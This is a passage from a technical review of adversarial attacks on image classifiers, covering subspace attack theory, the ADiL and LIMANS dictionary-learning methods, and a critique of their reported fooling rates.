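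Random subspaces are therefore good enough for an attacker with a large perturbation budget. Learned subspaces are more useful when the budget is small or k is very small. For example, restricting an attack to 100 random directions in ImageNet's space would multiply the necessary budget by 39. Learned directions also outperformed random ones in the black-box experiments of Liu and colleagues, although the gain came from their autoencoder, not its linear counterpart.

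### Other norms

The factor √(k/d) applies to the l2 norm. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues generalised it in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). They write the budget in the lp norm, the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes, which becomes the l∞ norm as p grows without limit. Every p has a partner q, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. According to their law, the success of PGD in a random k-dimensional subspace depends on the budget and the dimension only through the single quantity

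ε(k/d)^(1/q)

The derivation again uses a linear classifier, but the attacker can change only k randomly chosen input values. With a budget of ε, the largest change in the score is ε times the lq norm of the k corresponding weights. On average, those weights account for a fraction k/d of the sum of q-th powers over all d weights. Taking the q-th root gives a factor of (k/d)^(1/q) relative to an attack on all d values.

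For p = 2, q is also 2 and the factor is again the square root of k/d. For p = ∞, q is 1 and the factor is k/d. An attacker who controls 30 random input values of a CIFAR-10 image therefore needs ten times the usual l2 budget but 102 times the usual l∞ budget. The l∞ norm limits each value separately, so the attacker can't make up for the values they don't control by changing the others more.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the law on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They ran sixteen-step PGD over a grid of budgets ε and subspace dimensions k, with a new random subspace for each image, and recorded each network's error rate. The error curves for different k are separate when plotted against ε but nearly coincide when plotted against ε(k/d)^(1/q), for both p = 2 and p = ∞ on all three datasets. The attack's success dropped sharply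 only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions.

The agreement depended on careful tuning of the PGD step size. With some standard step sizes, PGD never used its whole perturbation budget, which would have made the attacks look weaker than they were. The step size was therefore chosen based on the budget, the number of steps and, for l∞, the dimension.

The law fails at p = 1. There q is infinite, so (k/d)^(1/q) equals 1 and the dimension would not matter. But the best l1 attack on a linear classifier puts the whole budget on the input value with the largest weight. An attacker who can change only k random values usually cannot change that one, and must use the value with the largest weight among the k. How much this weakens the attack depends on the distribution of the weights, which is not part of the averaging argument.

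If the weights follow a bell curve, the estimate by Godfrey and colleagues implies that an attack limited to 30 random values of a CIFAR-10 image needs about 1.7 times the l1 budget of an unrestricted attack. On MNIST, this correction improved the fit for the smallest subspaces but overshot for mid-sized ones. When at least a tenth of the dimensions were available, the curves were close together without the correction.

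The attack may be part of the problem. Under the l1 norm, its success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell at the highest budgets. This could not happen with a perfect search, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. A version that changed one input value per step did poorly at large budgets and failed on ImageNet, perhaps because it could change at most sixteen values in sixteen steps.

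Godfrey and colleagues note that for norms other than l2, including l∞, the proof works only if the subspace consists of changes to individual input values. This limit matters for dictionaries because an atom that changes every pixel can do much better. For example, suppose the weights are normally distributed and the attacker can add or subtract one random pattern of +1 and −1 over a whole CIFAR-10 image. This attack has about 1/√3,072, or 1/55, of the effect of the best l∞ attack, while changing one random pixel value has about 1/3,072 of that effect.

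### Margin and alignment in a nonlinear classifier

For a network, both the distance to the boundary and the share of the gradient inside V vary from image to image. In *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert combine the two into a lower limit on the fooling rate. They consider a classifier with two classes and an attacker who wants to move images from the positive class (f(x) > 0) to the negative one. The limit uses two quantities:

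- The margin, m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, estimates the distance from x to the boundary. For a linear classifier it is exact.
- The alignment, a(x) = ‖Π∇f(x)‖/‖∇f(x)‖, is the length that the gradient keeps after projection onto V, as a fraction of its full length.

If the classifier is linear near x, the attack succeeds when m(x) ≤ a(x)ε. An image's label is easy to flip if the image is close to the boundary or if V contains much of its gradient.

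The theorems allow for a gradient that changes along the way. Suppose the alignment is at least α for all but a share s of the images, and the gradient has length at least β for all but a share γ. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then, for budgets up to αβ/L,

fooling rate ≥ (share of images with m(x) ≤ αε/2) − s − γ

If V is random, the limit applies to the average over V. The proof takes one step of length t along the projected gradient, which lowers the score by at least a(x)‖∇f(x)‖t − Lt²/2. Without the second term, the step would reach the boundary at t = m(x)/a(x). If the image is close enough to the boundary, the second term at most doubles that distance, which explains the 2 in the formula.

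The cap on the budget is necessary. If the negative class occupies a ball and the attacker can only move left and right, an image above the ball will never enter it, however large the budget.

A second theorem suits networks that are almost linear around each image. If the gradient changes by no more than θ within a distance R, then for budgets up to R

fooling rate ≥ (share of images with m(x) ≤ (α − θ/β)ε) − s − γ

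This requires α to be larger than θ/β. For a linear classifier, θ is zero and the result reduces to the projection formula. Dohmatob and colleagues also prove a matching upper limit. If f is convex and the alignment never exceeds α, the fooling rate can't exceed the share of images with m(x) ≤ αε.

One example uses inputs from a standard normal distribution and a flat decision boundary through the origin. In d = 3,072 dimensions, a typical input has length 55. An attacker restricted to 55 random directions can flip the classification of about 68% of the positive inputs with perturbations of length 7.4, or 13% of a typical input's length. With all directions available, a length of 1 is enough for the same rate.

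Suppose the subspace is spanned by the top k singular vectors of the scaled gradients, and let S be the share of the scaled gradients' energy that these vectors capture. By the theorem, for any α below √S, the alignment is below α for at most a fraction (1 − S)/(1 − α²) of images. Kamath and colleagues' guarantee for a single direction contains the same expression. If S is 0.9, at most about 13% of images have an alignment below 0.5, so at least about 87% would need no more than twice the unrestricted budget on a flat boundary.

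This is a weaker guarantee than the 5% in the worked example, where 90% was the share for the one weight vector that mattered. Here the share is an average over images, and some images may have gradients almost entirely outside the subspace, so a dictionary with a high average can still fail to flip a group of images.

Dohmatob and colleagues ran PGD inside random subspaces of several sizes. They tested two-layer networks with random inner weights on simulated data, a fully trained LeNet that separated the digits 0 and 8, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The measured fooling rates exceeded the theoretical limits in every case. They also tested the top direction from 1,000 gradients, and its fooling rate rose rapidly with the budget. An adversarially trained LeNet was only slightly harder to fool.

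For the trained LeNet, however, they set θ to zero and R to infinity, which treats the network as exactly linear. The linear formula gave a safe underestimate in this test, but that doesn't show that the network meets the theorem's conditions. The limits can also be well below the measured rates, so they are more useful for explaining why subspace attacks work than for predicting how often they succeed.

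### Flat and curved boundaries

Two theorems by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give lengths sufficient for a single vector to fool a classifier on most images. These lengths are multiples of the length of an image's smallest adversarial perturbation, which both theorems assume is the same for every image.

The first assumes that the boundary is flat near each image. Suppose an m-dimensional subspace contains most of every image's smallest perturbation, so that its projection keeps at least a fraction c of its length. Then some vector of length at most

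1.65√m / (s·c)

fools the classifier on all but a share s of the images, if the attacker can either add or subtract it. The proof draws the vector at random from the subspace. A random vector in m dimensions has only about 1/√m of its length along any given direction, so it must be about √m times as long to cross the boundary.

The dictionary avoids this extra length by choosing a direction within the subspace for each image. If 30 dimensions hold 90% of the squared length of every image's smallest perturbation, c is 0.95. The theorem then guarantees that a single direction can fool 80% of images at a length of 48. A dictionary whose 30 atoms span those dimensions can fool every image at a length of 1.05. The 48 is an upper limit on the length needed, so a well-chosen universal perturbation could be much shorter.

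For deep networks, the flat model gives lengths too large to explain the universal perturbations that researchers have found. The second theorem therefore uses curvature. It assumes an m-dimensional subspace in which, along most directions, the boundary bends around the image and stays inside a circle of radius 1/κ. A step sideways then leaves the circle, whether it goes left or right. Apart from the cases where the boundary doesn't bend this way, a vector of length at most

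(1/κ)√(2 ln(2/s)/m) + 1/√κ

fools the classifier on all but a share s of images, with no need to choose a sign. If κ is 0.1 and m is 30, a length of 7.1 is enough for 80% of images. More dimensions now help, because a random vector from a larger subspace is less likely to point far away from the nearest boundary.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found such bending in CaffeNet and LeNet. The boundary curved strongly along the universal perturbations from their earlier algorithm, which does not use curvature, and was nearly flat along random directions. This reconciles the theorem with the results of Fawzi and colleagues, whose √(d/k) factor requires a flat boundary, because random subspaces mostly miss the few curved directions. A dictionary trained to raise the loss may well include those directions, in which case the projection formula would underestimate what the dictionary can do.

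### Assumptions that fail for trained networks

Dohmatob and colleagues say they cannot extend their theorems to fully trained networks. Their first limit applies only when the gradient changes gradually. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, and its gradient jumps where two pieces meet.

The second limit tolerates small jumps, but the proof of its condition covers only two special cases. In the first, the inner weights are random, training adjusts only the last layer, and every layer must be extremely wide. For a two-layer network, the minimum width is, up to a constant, the 80th power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, which is about 10⁶⁷ when that layer has 1,000 units. The second is a two-layer network in the "lazy regime", where training hardly moves the weights from their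 starting values.

The near-linearity assumption also becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows. Tests by Fawzi and colleagues support it up to about ten times the size of the smallest perturbation, but the l2 budget in the earlier CaffeNet test was roughly thirty times that size.

Some theorems don't apply to real photographs because of what they assume about the images. An earlier version of *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* proves that if a class's images are spread evenly through a bounded region, a random vector about √d times shorter than a typical image fools the classifier almost every time. For ImageNet, that would be about 0.3% of an image's length. But in the CaffeNet test, random vectors 4% as long as the image fooled the network on only 10% of images.

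Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of assumption directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. They shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, which changes d but keeps the content. As d grew, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the image space, contrary to what most such theories assume. Attacks still became easier as resolution increased, both for standard networks and for those built to resist attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry and the data or the design of the networks.

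A few theorems do cover trained networks, but only small ones. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. In the settings covered by the proof, training leads to a network that a single small perturbation can fool on every example in the dataset, even when a robust network would fit the data equally well.

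*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for data in clusters that have little correlation with one another. A single perturbation, added or subtracted, works for many inputs and on every two-layer network that training might reach. This is equivalent to a dictionary with one atom and a coefficient of plus or minus a constant. But Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, proved that replacing ReLU with a polynomial ReLU makes the trained network robust on such data. So even in this simple setting, the shared direction depends on the activation function as well as the data.

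## Learning a dictionary with sparse coefficients: ADiL

Singular vectors summarise perturbations that another attack has computed. Frecon, Anquetil, Gasso and Canu instead learned the atoms directly, by minimising a loss at the perturbed images. They called the method SCADA (Sparse Coding of ADversarial Attacks) in their April 2021 paper, *Adversarial Dictionary Learning*, but had renamed it ADiL by the time of a talk with the same title that June.

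"Sparse" means most of an image's coefficients are zero. The idea comes from signal processing, where dictionary learning describes each signal in a collection as a sum of a few atoms. ADiL's atoms have to change the classifier's answer instead of reproducing the signals.

### The objective

The training data are N images, each with a target class tᵢ that differs from the class the classifier predicts. ADiL looks for atoms and coefficients that

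minimise Σᵢ [ λ₁‖vᵢ‖₁ + λ₂‖Dvᵢ‖₂² + H(f(xᵢ + Dvᵢ), tᵢ) ], subject to ‖d_m‖₂ ≤ 1 for every atom

Here f(x) is the list of class scores, and λ₁ and λ₂ are positive weights that the attacker sets by hand.

The last term, H, is the cross-entropy, or minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the target class. With ten equally likely classes, it is 2.3. It drops to 0.69 when the target class has a probability of one half, and approaches zero as that probability approaches one. Frecon and colleagues targeted the class that the classifier ranked second on the clean image, which is usually the easiest to reach.

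The λ₂ term penalizes long perturbations but sets no fixed limit on their length. If v is zero, the first two terms vanish and only the clean image's cross-entropy H₀ remains. Any solution at least as good as v = 0 must therefore have ‖Dv‖₂ ≤ √(H₀/λ₂). For H₀ = 2.3, this bound is 4.8 at λ₂ = 0.1 and 48 at λ₂ = 0.001. A CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.5 has a length of about 28, so a small λ₂ hardly restricts the perturbation.

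ADiL can also make a perturbation larger than it needs to be to fool the classifier. When the classifier is evenly split between the old class and the target, the cross-entropy H is still 0.69, so the perturbation keeps growing until further growth would raise the penalties by more than it lowers H. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so we should expect a longer perturbation from ADiL for the same image, unless its penalties are heavy.

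The λ₁ term makes v sparse. The l1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and its slope stays the same however small a nonzero coefficient gets. The slope of a squared penalty shrinks toward zero as a coefficient does, so it would leave many small nonzero coefficients. At a solution, an atom's coefficient is zero unless a small move along that atom lowers the other two terms at a rate of at least λ₁.

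Without the limit on the atoms' length, the l1 penalty could be reduced without changing any perturbation. For example, multiplying an atom by ten and dividing its coefficients by ten would cut its l1 penalty to a tenth. Because longer atoms allow smaller coefficients, every atom in use has a length of exactly 1 at the minimum. A coefficient of 0.6 then means that the atom contributes a vector of length 0.6.

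A simplified case connects this objective to the singular-value test. Suppose that the cross-entropy changed linearly with the perturbation, with gradient gᵢ at image i, and that λ₁ were zero. For atoms of length 1 at right angles to one another, the best coefficients would be

vᵢ = −Dᵀgᵢ / (2λ₂)

With fixed gradients gᵢ and no sparsity penalty, the optimal coefficients would lower the objective by ‖Dᵀgᵢ‖²/(4λ₂) for each image. The best dictionary would then capture the most energy of the gradients, so its atoms would span the same subspace as the leading singular vectors. ADiL gives a different answer because it recomputes the gradients at the perturbed images and penalizes perturbations that use many atoms.

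### One iteration

Ordinary dictionary learning alternates between finding the coefficients with the atoms fixed and finding the atoms with the coefficients fixed. These problems are easier than finding both at once because each is convex, so any local minimum is also global. The network in ADiL's objective makes both problems non-convex, so Frecon and colleagues update the atoms and coefficients together.

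The algorithm starts with random atoms and all coefficients at zero. Each iteration then has four steps:

1. Gradient step. Pass every perturbed image through the network and back to get gᵢ, the gradient of its cross-entropy, and add 2λ₂Dvᵢ to get rᵢ. The gradient for the coefficients of image i is Dᵀrᵢ, and the gradient for atom m is Σᵢ vᵢₘrᵢ. Move the atoms and coefficients against their gradients with a step size γ.
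2. Projection. Shrink any atom longer than 1 to length 1.
3. Soft-thresholding. Move each coefficient towards zero by γλ₁, stopping at zero. If γλ₁ is 0.1, the coefficients (0.45, −0.07, 0.02) become (0.35, 0, 0).
4. Backtracking. Check whether the objective has fallen by enough, compared with the fall that a simple local model predicts. If not, shorten the whole move by a fixed factor and check again.

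Images come to share atoms because, in the first step, each atom moves along a weighted sum of the images' gradients. Each weight is the image's coefficient for that atom, so an image with a coefficient of zero does not affect the atom, and a negative coefficient reverses the direction in which the image pushes it.

All coefficients start at zero, so the gradients for the atoms are also zero, and only the projection changes the atoms in the first iteration. This change is large because a random atom for CIFAR-10 starts with a length of about 55. The gradients begin to update the atoms once some images have non-zero coefficients.

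### Convergence and its smoothness assumption

*On the convergence of a linesearch based proximal-gradient method for nonconvex optimization* (Bonettini, Loris and colleagues, 2016) provides the convergence guarantee for ADiL. Every limit point of the iterates, meaning a point that some subsequence of them converges to, is a stationary point, and the objective converges to its value there. If the objective also has the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, a condition on its shape near such points, the atoms and coefficients converge to a single stationary point.

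At a stationary point, no small change improves the objective to first order. Such a point may be a local minimum whose dictionary is far worse than the best one, so two runs that start from different random atoms can produce dictionaries of different quality.

Frecon and colleagues argue, reasonably, that many functions in neural networks have the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property. The theorem's other assumption, that the gradient of the smooth part of the objective is Lipschitz continuous, is harder to meet. It means that the gradient changes by at most some constant times the distance moved. The proof uses this constant to limit how far the algorithm can be from a stationary point after a short step.

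The LeNet in their experiment isn't smooth, as they acknowledge. They apply the method anyway because an iteration is unlikely to land exactly where the gradient jumps. A gradient would then exist at each iteration, but the theorem's smoothness condition would still fail. The slope of |z|, for example, is −1 just left of zero and +1 just right of it, so it changes by 2 over an arbitrarily small distance even if no iteration lands on zero. For such a network, backtracking still ensures that each accepted step lowers the objective, but the theorem no longer guarantees where the sequence ends up.

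Frecon and colleagues also mention that the Lipschitz regularity of networks is difficult to study. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proved that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends this from the l2 norm to every lp norm. This constant limits how fast the network's output changes, not how fast its gradient changes. ADiL doesn't need the value of either limit, since backtracking finds a workable step size by trial. The obstacle for a ReLU network is that its gradient has no Lipschitz constant.

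### The stochastic version

Each ADiL iteration passes all N images through the network, and each backtracking check does so again. This is practical for 128 small images but not for a large training set. The June talk therefore added a stochastic version, SADiL, which estimates the gradient by computing it on a random batch and multiplying by N divided by the batch size.

SADiL also alternates, updating the atoms first and then computing the coefficients' gradient with the new atoms. Images outside the batch contribute no gradient, so soft-thresholding only shrinks their coefficients. The larger multiplier compensates for this shrinkage when those images enter a later batch. The update has no backtracking, and Frecon and colleagues claim convergence proofs only for the full-batch version.

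### Attacking a new image

To find the coefficients for a new image, the attacker runs the same algorithm without the steps that update the atoms. The attacker then clips every value of x + Dv to between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image. Clipping can take the perturbation slightly outside the span of the atoms.

The paper gives the coefficients for two attacks on LeNet, with eight atoms and λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1. For a picture of a frog with "deer" as the target, they are

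v = (0, 0.6269, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.7819)

The perturbation is therefore 0.6269d₂ − 0.7819d₈. It adds red and removes green in the lower right of the picture, where the frog is. The other attack targets "dog" and uses three atoms, with coefficients 0.3351, −0.5497 and 0.0210.

The coefficients of the frog attack give a rough idea of its size. If the two atoms have length 1 and are at right angles, the perturbation's length is √(0.6269² + 0.7819²), or 1.00. Each of the 3,072 values then typically changes by 0.018, or between four and five steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The l1 penalty is 0.14 and the l2 penalty 0.10, both small compared with how much an attack can reduce the cross-entropy. If the atoms have length 1 but meet at a different angle, the perturbation's length is still at most 1.41, the sum of the absolute coefficients.

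On a laptop, learning took about half a second per iteration, or nine minutes for a thousand iterations. Each attack then took 1.5 seconds. ADiL is therefore much slower to attack with than a universal perturbation, but its coefficients are fitted to each image.

### The LeNet experiment

Frecon and colleagues used a LeNet with 62.8% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They learned the eight atoms from 128 test images and attacked another 128. The dictionary has 24,576 entries, so it could easily fit peculiarities of the images it was learned from, and only the results on the second group are informative.

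They measured perturbation size by the relative mean square error (rMSE), the average over the test images of the size of Dv divided by the size of x. The name suggests that both sizes are squared lengths. If so, the square root of the rMSE gives a typical relative length, so an rMSE of 0.01 means that the perturbation is typically a tenth as long as the image. If the sizes are plain lengths, it is typically one hundredth as long.

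In a plot of fooling rate against rMSE, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool produced small perturbations but often failed to fool the network. The universal perturbation fooled it more often but was much larger. ADiL fell in between, and where it fell depended heavily on λ₁ and λ₂. Frecon and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1 and considered λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.001 a good compromise.

Lowering λ₂ raised both the fooling rate and the rMSE, as expected from a weaker penalty on size. Raising λ₁ also raised both, which is odd. If the minimisation were exact, a heavier l1 penalty could never increase the total l1 norm of the training coefficients, and that norm is an upper limit on the perturbations' total length. But the algorithm finds only stationary points, so different values of λ₁ may have led it to different dictionaries.

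The learned atoms show spatial patterns instead of random noise. Sparsity makes these patterns easier to inspect because each attack uses only a few atoms. Frecon and colleagues regard the patterns as the network's most common weaknesses. The frog example supports this interpretation, but it's only one picture, and nobody has shown that the patterns explain the network's errors on most images.

### ResNet18 and perturbations of unequal size

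The talk added results for ResNet18, a more modern network, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, fooling rate | CIFAR-10, rMSE | ImageNet, fooling rate | ImageNet, rMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.69% | 0.0091 | 22.66% | 0.00054 |
| DeepFool | 74.22% | 0.0056 | 17.19% | 0.00022 |
| C&W | 74.22% | 0.032 | 3.91% | 0.00025 |
| ADiL | 90.63% | 0.071 | 38.28% | 0.0458 |
| Universal perturbation | 77.34% | 0.747 | 100% | 1.52 |

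ADiL fooled the network more often than all three specific attacks on both datasets. But its perturbations were much larger, as the next table shows for PGD and the universal perturbation.

| Comparison | Ratio of lengths, if rMSE uses plain lengths | Ratio of lengths, if rMSE uses squared lengths |
|---|---|---|
| ADiL to PGD, CIFAR-10 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| ADiL to PGD, ImageNet | 85 | 9.2 |
| Universal to ADiL, CIFAR-10 | 10.5 | 3.2 |
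| Universal to ADiL, ImageNet | 33 | 5.8 |

A higher fooling rate doesn't show that an attack is better if its perturbations are also larger. A specific attack can perturb in any direction, so it can use every perturbation Dv that ADiL can build. If it searches perfectly, it can never do worse than ADiL at the same perturbation size. If PGD does worse in a table, it either was limited to smaller perturbations or searched badly.

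Results from other studies suggest how PGD and similar attacks would have performed if allowed larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, ADiL's rMSE corresponds to an average perturbation length of about 2 for a mid-grey image, or about 7 if the rMSE is computed from squared lengths. Paiton and colleagues reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy to zero on their CIFAR-10 images using image-specific perturbations of length 0.5.

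The same holds on ImageNet. ADiL's rMSE there corresponds to a typical change of 6 brightness steps on a mid-grey image, or 27 if the rMSE uses squares. In Rossolini's tests, PGD fooled a ResNet-50 practically every time with changes of at most 4 steps. ADiL's 38% was on a different network, ResNet18, but the gap between that and near-certain success is probably too wide for the difference in networks to explain.

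The other specific attacks seem just as handicapped. DeepFool fooled AlexNet on every image in the tests of Jetley and colleagues, but it reached only 17% on ImageNet here, and C&W reached 4%. Tight limits on the number of steps or poor settings are more likely causes than robustness in ResNet18.

The problem is common in this field. *AttackBench* (2024) points out that each new attack seems to beat its predecessors, but is tested with a different setup, settings and number of passes through the network. It also found implementation faults that keep many attacks from finding better perturbations, or from running at all. The benchmark gives all attacks the same maximum number of passes and measures how close each one comes to the smallest possible perturbation.

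A fair test of ADiL could compare fooling rates at a fixed perturbation budget, or plot each attack's fooling rate over a range of perturbation sizes. The LeNet plot partly does the second, since it covers twelve settings of λ₁ and λ₂ for ADiL. But it has only one entry for each competing attack, so it doesn't show how PGD would have done at ADiL's perturbation size.

The comparison with the universal perturbation is more favourable to ADiL. On CIFAR-10, ADiL had a higher fooling rate even though its perturbations were smaller. On ImageNet, the universal perturbation always succeeded, but it had a larger norm than the images themselves on any reading of the rMSE.

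However, that is a poor example of a universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe theirs as almost imperceptible, and one fooled CaffeNet on 85% of images at about 4% of the average image's length. ADiL's ImageNet perturbations were at least as long in relative terms, at 4.6% or 21%, and fooled ResNet18 on 38% of images. The networks are different, and the amount of training data may be too, but the table is no evidence that ADiL would beat a well-made universal perturbation on ImageNet.

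### How much 128 images can show

Every fooling rate for ResNet18 corresponds to a whole number of images out of 128. For example, 90.63% is 116 images and 54.69% is 70. So the talk's experiments evidently used 128 test images, like the original LeNet experiment.

For a fooling rate p measured on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 128, it is at most 4.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, which gives the following margins:

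| Dataset | ADiL | PGD | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.6% ± 5 | 54.7% ± 9 | 77.3% ± 7 |
| ImageNet | 38.3% ± 8 | 22.7% ± 7 | 100% (at least about 97%) |

If we treat the samples as independent, ADiL leads the universal perturbation by 13 ± 9 points on CIFAR-10, and it leads PGD by 36 ± 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 ± 11 on ImageNet. Chance in the choice of test images is therefore unlikely to explain ADiL's lead. The unequal sizes are a much more serious problem.

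These margins don't account for how the fooling rate could change if the dictionary were learned from different images or different random starting atoms. The published results give one figure per attack and dataset, so we can't tell how large this effect is.

### Defence

Frecon and colleagues also proposed using the dictionary to protect a network by adding perturbed images with their correct labels to its training set. Their talk describes two ways to make these images. The first uses the perturbations that ADiL found for the training images. The second keeps the atoms but draws new coefficients at random from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked bell shape) fitted to those ADiL found. This lets the defender produce as many different perturbations as needed without running an attack for each.

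They tested a defence on LeNet against attackers with dictionaries of different sizes.

| Atoms in the attacker's dictionary | Fooling rate without defence | Fooling rate with defence | Reduction in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.78% | 15.62% | 10.2 |
| 5 | 56.25% | 30.46% | 25.8 |
| 10 | 60.15% | 53.90% | 6.3 |
| 15 | 46.09% | 44.53% | 1.6 |
| 20 | 57.81% | 56.25% | 1.6 |

The defence nearly halved the success of an attacker using five atoms. Against 15 and 20 atoms, it saved two of 128 images each. The last three reductions have a margin of error of about 12 points, so they are compatible with no effect. The reduction for two atoms is barely larger than its margin of 10 points.

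One plausible reason is that a larger dictionary gives the attacker more directions to use. Training on perturbed images makes the network less sensitive to the perturbation directions in those images, but an attacker with 20 atoms can switch to others. The table also omits perturbation sizes. ADiL has no fixed budget, so an attacker might keep the same fooling rate against a defended network by using larger perturbations. In that case, the defence would be more effective than the fooling rates suggest.

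Without a defence, increasing the number of atoms from two to five more than doubled the fooling rate, but 20 atoms fooled the network on only two more images than five did. With 15, the rate was 14 points lower than with 10, slightly more than the margin of error. An attacker with 15 atoms can match one with 10 by setting five coefficients to zero, so the lower rate can't come from a lack of suitable perturbations. The optimiser may have found a worse dictionary, or it may have traded success for smaller perturbations.

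### Transfer to other networks

In the June talk, Frecon and colleagues still listed transferability as an open question. The abstract of a later version of *Adversarial Dictionary Learning* reports "great transferability on different deep network architectures" but gives no fooling rates or perturbation sizes. A large perturbation can fool many networks simply because it is large, so the size matters as much here as in the comparison with PGD.

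In the first paper, Frecon and colleagues mention unpublished preliminary experiments in which the patterns in the atoms depended on the network's architecture as well as on the dataset. If so, a dictionary learned on LeNet should be less effective on a different kind of network. It could still transfer partly, because two dictionaries with different atoms can span overlapping subspaces.

Members of the same group later made stronger claims. The abstract of *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space* reports "significant ability in transferability" for LIMANS, ADiL's successor. In *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, Liu and Canu (2025) describe the adversarial space learned on one network as model-agnostic. They apply a non-linear projection after combining the directions, so their result doesn't carry over directly to ADiL's purely linear perturbations.

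## LIMANS, a linear model of the adversarial noise space

ADiL's fooling rates are hard to compare with those of PGD because ADiL penalises long perturbations without limiting their length. ADiL's four creators, including Frecon (now publishing as Patracone), worked with Yuan Liu on a later method, LIMANS, which they presented in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space* at the machine-learning conference ECML PKDD in September 2024. Like ADiL, LIMANS combines a shared dictionary of directions with coefficients fitted to each image.

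According to the abstract, experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show that LIMANS produces "specific and robust" attacks with high probability, gives a deeper understanding of the flaws of neural networks, and transfers well. The abstract gives no fooling rates, perturbation budgets or numbers of atoms, so it doesn't show how LIMANS compares with PGD or with a good universal perturbation.

The missing figures matter because ADiL's abstract overstated its results. The version of the abstract on Anquetil's website claims higher fooling rates than state-of-the-art attacks "for smaller adversarial perturbations". In the LeNet experiment, ADiL's perturbations were smaller than the universal perturbation but larger than those of FGSM, PGD and DeepFool.

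Two of the claims for LIMANS, robustness and transfer, also depend on definitions that the abstract leaves out. A "robust" attack could be one that still works after someone compresses or crops the image, or one that works against an adversarially trained classifier. Success in one sense doesn't imply success in the other. Transfer could mean reusing a finished perturbation on the target classifier, or refitting the coefficients on that classifier, which is an easier test.

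A small dictionary can't represent every adversarial perturbation exactly, although the abstract also describes LIMANS as a way to frame "any specific adversarial perturbation" as a combination of universal directions. Even in the four-pixel example, the two atoms couldn't reproduce the best unrestricted attack.

LIMANS has two stochastic gradient algorithms, which learn both the directions and the attacks. Like SADiL, they should be practical for many more images than ADiL's 128. Learning a large dictionary probably requires more images, since 100 atoms for ImageNet contain 15 million numbers.

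### Why a hard budget is awkward

A fair comparison with PGD requires a hard budget, ‖Dv‖ ≤ ε. PGD changes δ directly, so it can enforce the budget by clipping or shortening δ after each step. In a dictionary attack, the budget applies to Dv but the unknown is v. If a gradient step leads to coefficients u that break the budget, the exact projection is the solution of another optimisation problem:

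minimise ‖v − u‖₂² over v, subject to ‖Dv‖ ≤ ε

For the l2 norm, if the atoms are orthonormal, ‖Dv‖₂ equals ‖v‖₂, and the exact projection just shortens u to length ε. The attacker can convert any dictionary to this form without changing its span. A fixed dictionary needs only one conversion, but during learning the attacker must repeat it whenever the atoms change. The conversion also mixes the atoms, so a perturbation that used two of the old atoms may need all of the new ones, which would defeat the purpose of ADiL's sparsity penalty.

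The projection is harder to compute for the l∞ norm. Each input value has an upper and a lower limit, and each limit is an inequality involving all the atoms that change that value. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the projection has to satisfy 301,056 inequalities. The problem is convex, so standard methods can solve it, but there is generally no formula for the answer, and the attacker has to solve the problem again at every step for every image.

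Clipping Dv doesn't solve the problem, because the result may lie outside the span of the atoms. Suppose the atoms are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1), which both change the second pixel. The coefficients (0.09, 0.05) give the perturbation (0.09, 0.14, 0, 0.05), which exceeds an l∞ budget of 0.10. Clipping gives (0.09, 0.10, 0, 0.05). No coefficients produce this vector, since the second value must equal the sum of the first and last. The exact projection lowers both coefficients by 0.02, to (0.07, 0.03), and gives (0.07, 0.10, 0, 0.03).

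### Rescaling or a penalty

The cheapest alternative is to multiply all the coefficients by the same factor whenever the perturbation is too large:

v ← v · ε/‖Dv‖

The result always meets the budget and stays in the span, but a single value over the limit shrinks the whole perturbation, including the parts that were below the limit.

In the original four-pixel example, the atoms are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), the starting score is 0.9, and the coefficients change the score by 4v₁ + v₂. An l∞ budget of 0.18 is just enough to reach the decision boundary, with v = (−0.18, −0.18). But every gradient step changes the coefficients in the ratio 4 to 1, and rescaling preserves this ratio. An attack that starts from zero therefore ends at (−0.18, −0.045), where the score is still 0.135, however many steps it takes. It would need a budget of about 0.21 to succeed.

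The outcome also depends on the lengths of the atoms, although these don't affect the subspace. If the second atom were (0, 0, 0, 2), the gradient with respect to its coefficient would be twice as large, and each unit of that coefficient would add twice as much to the perturbation. Gradient steps with rescaling would then find the best perturbation.

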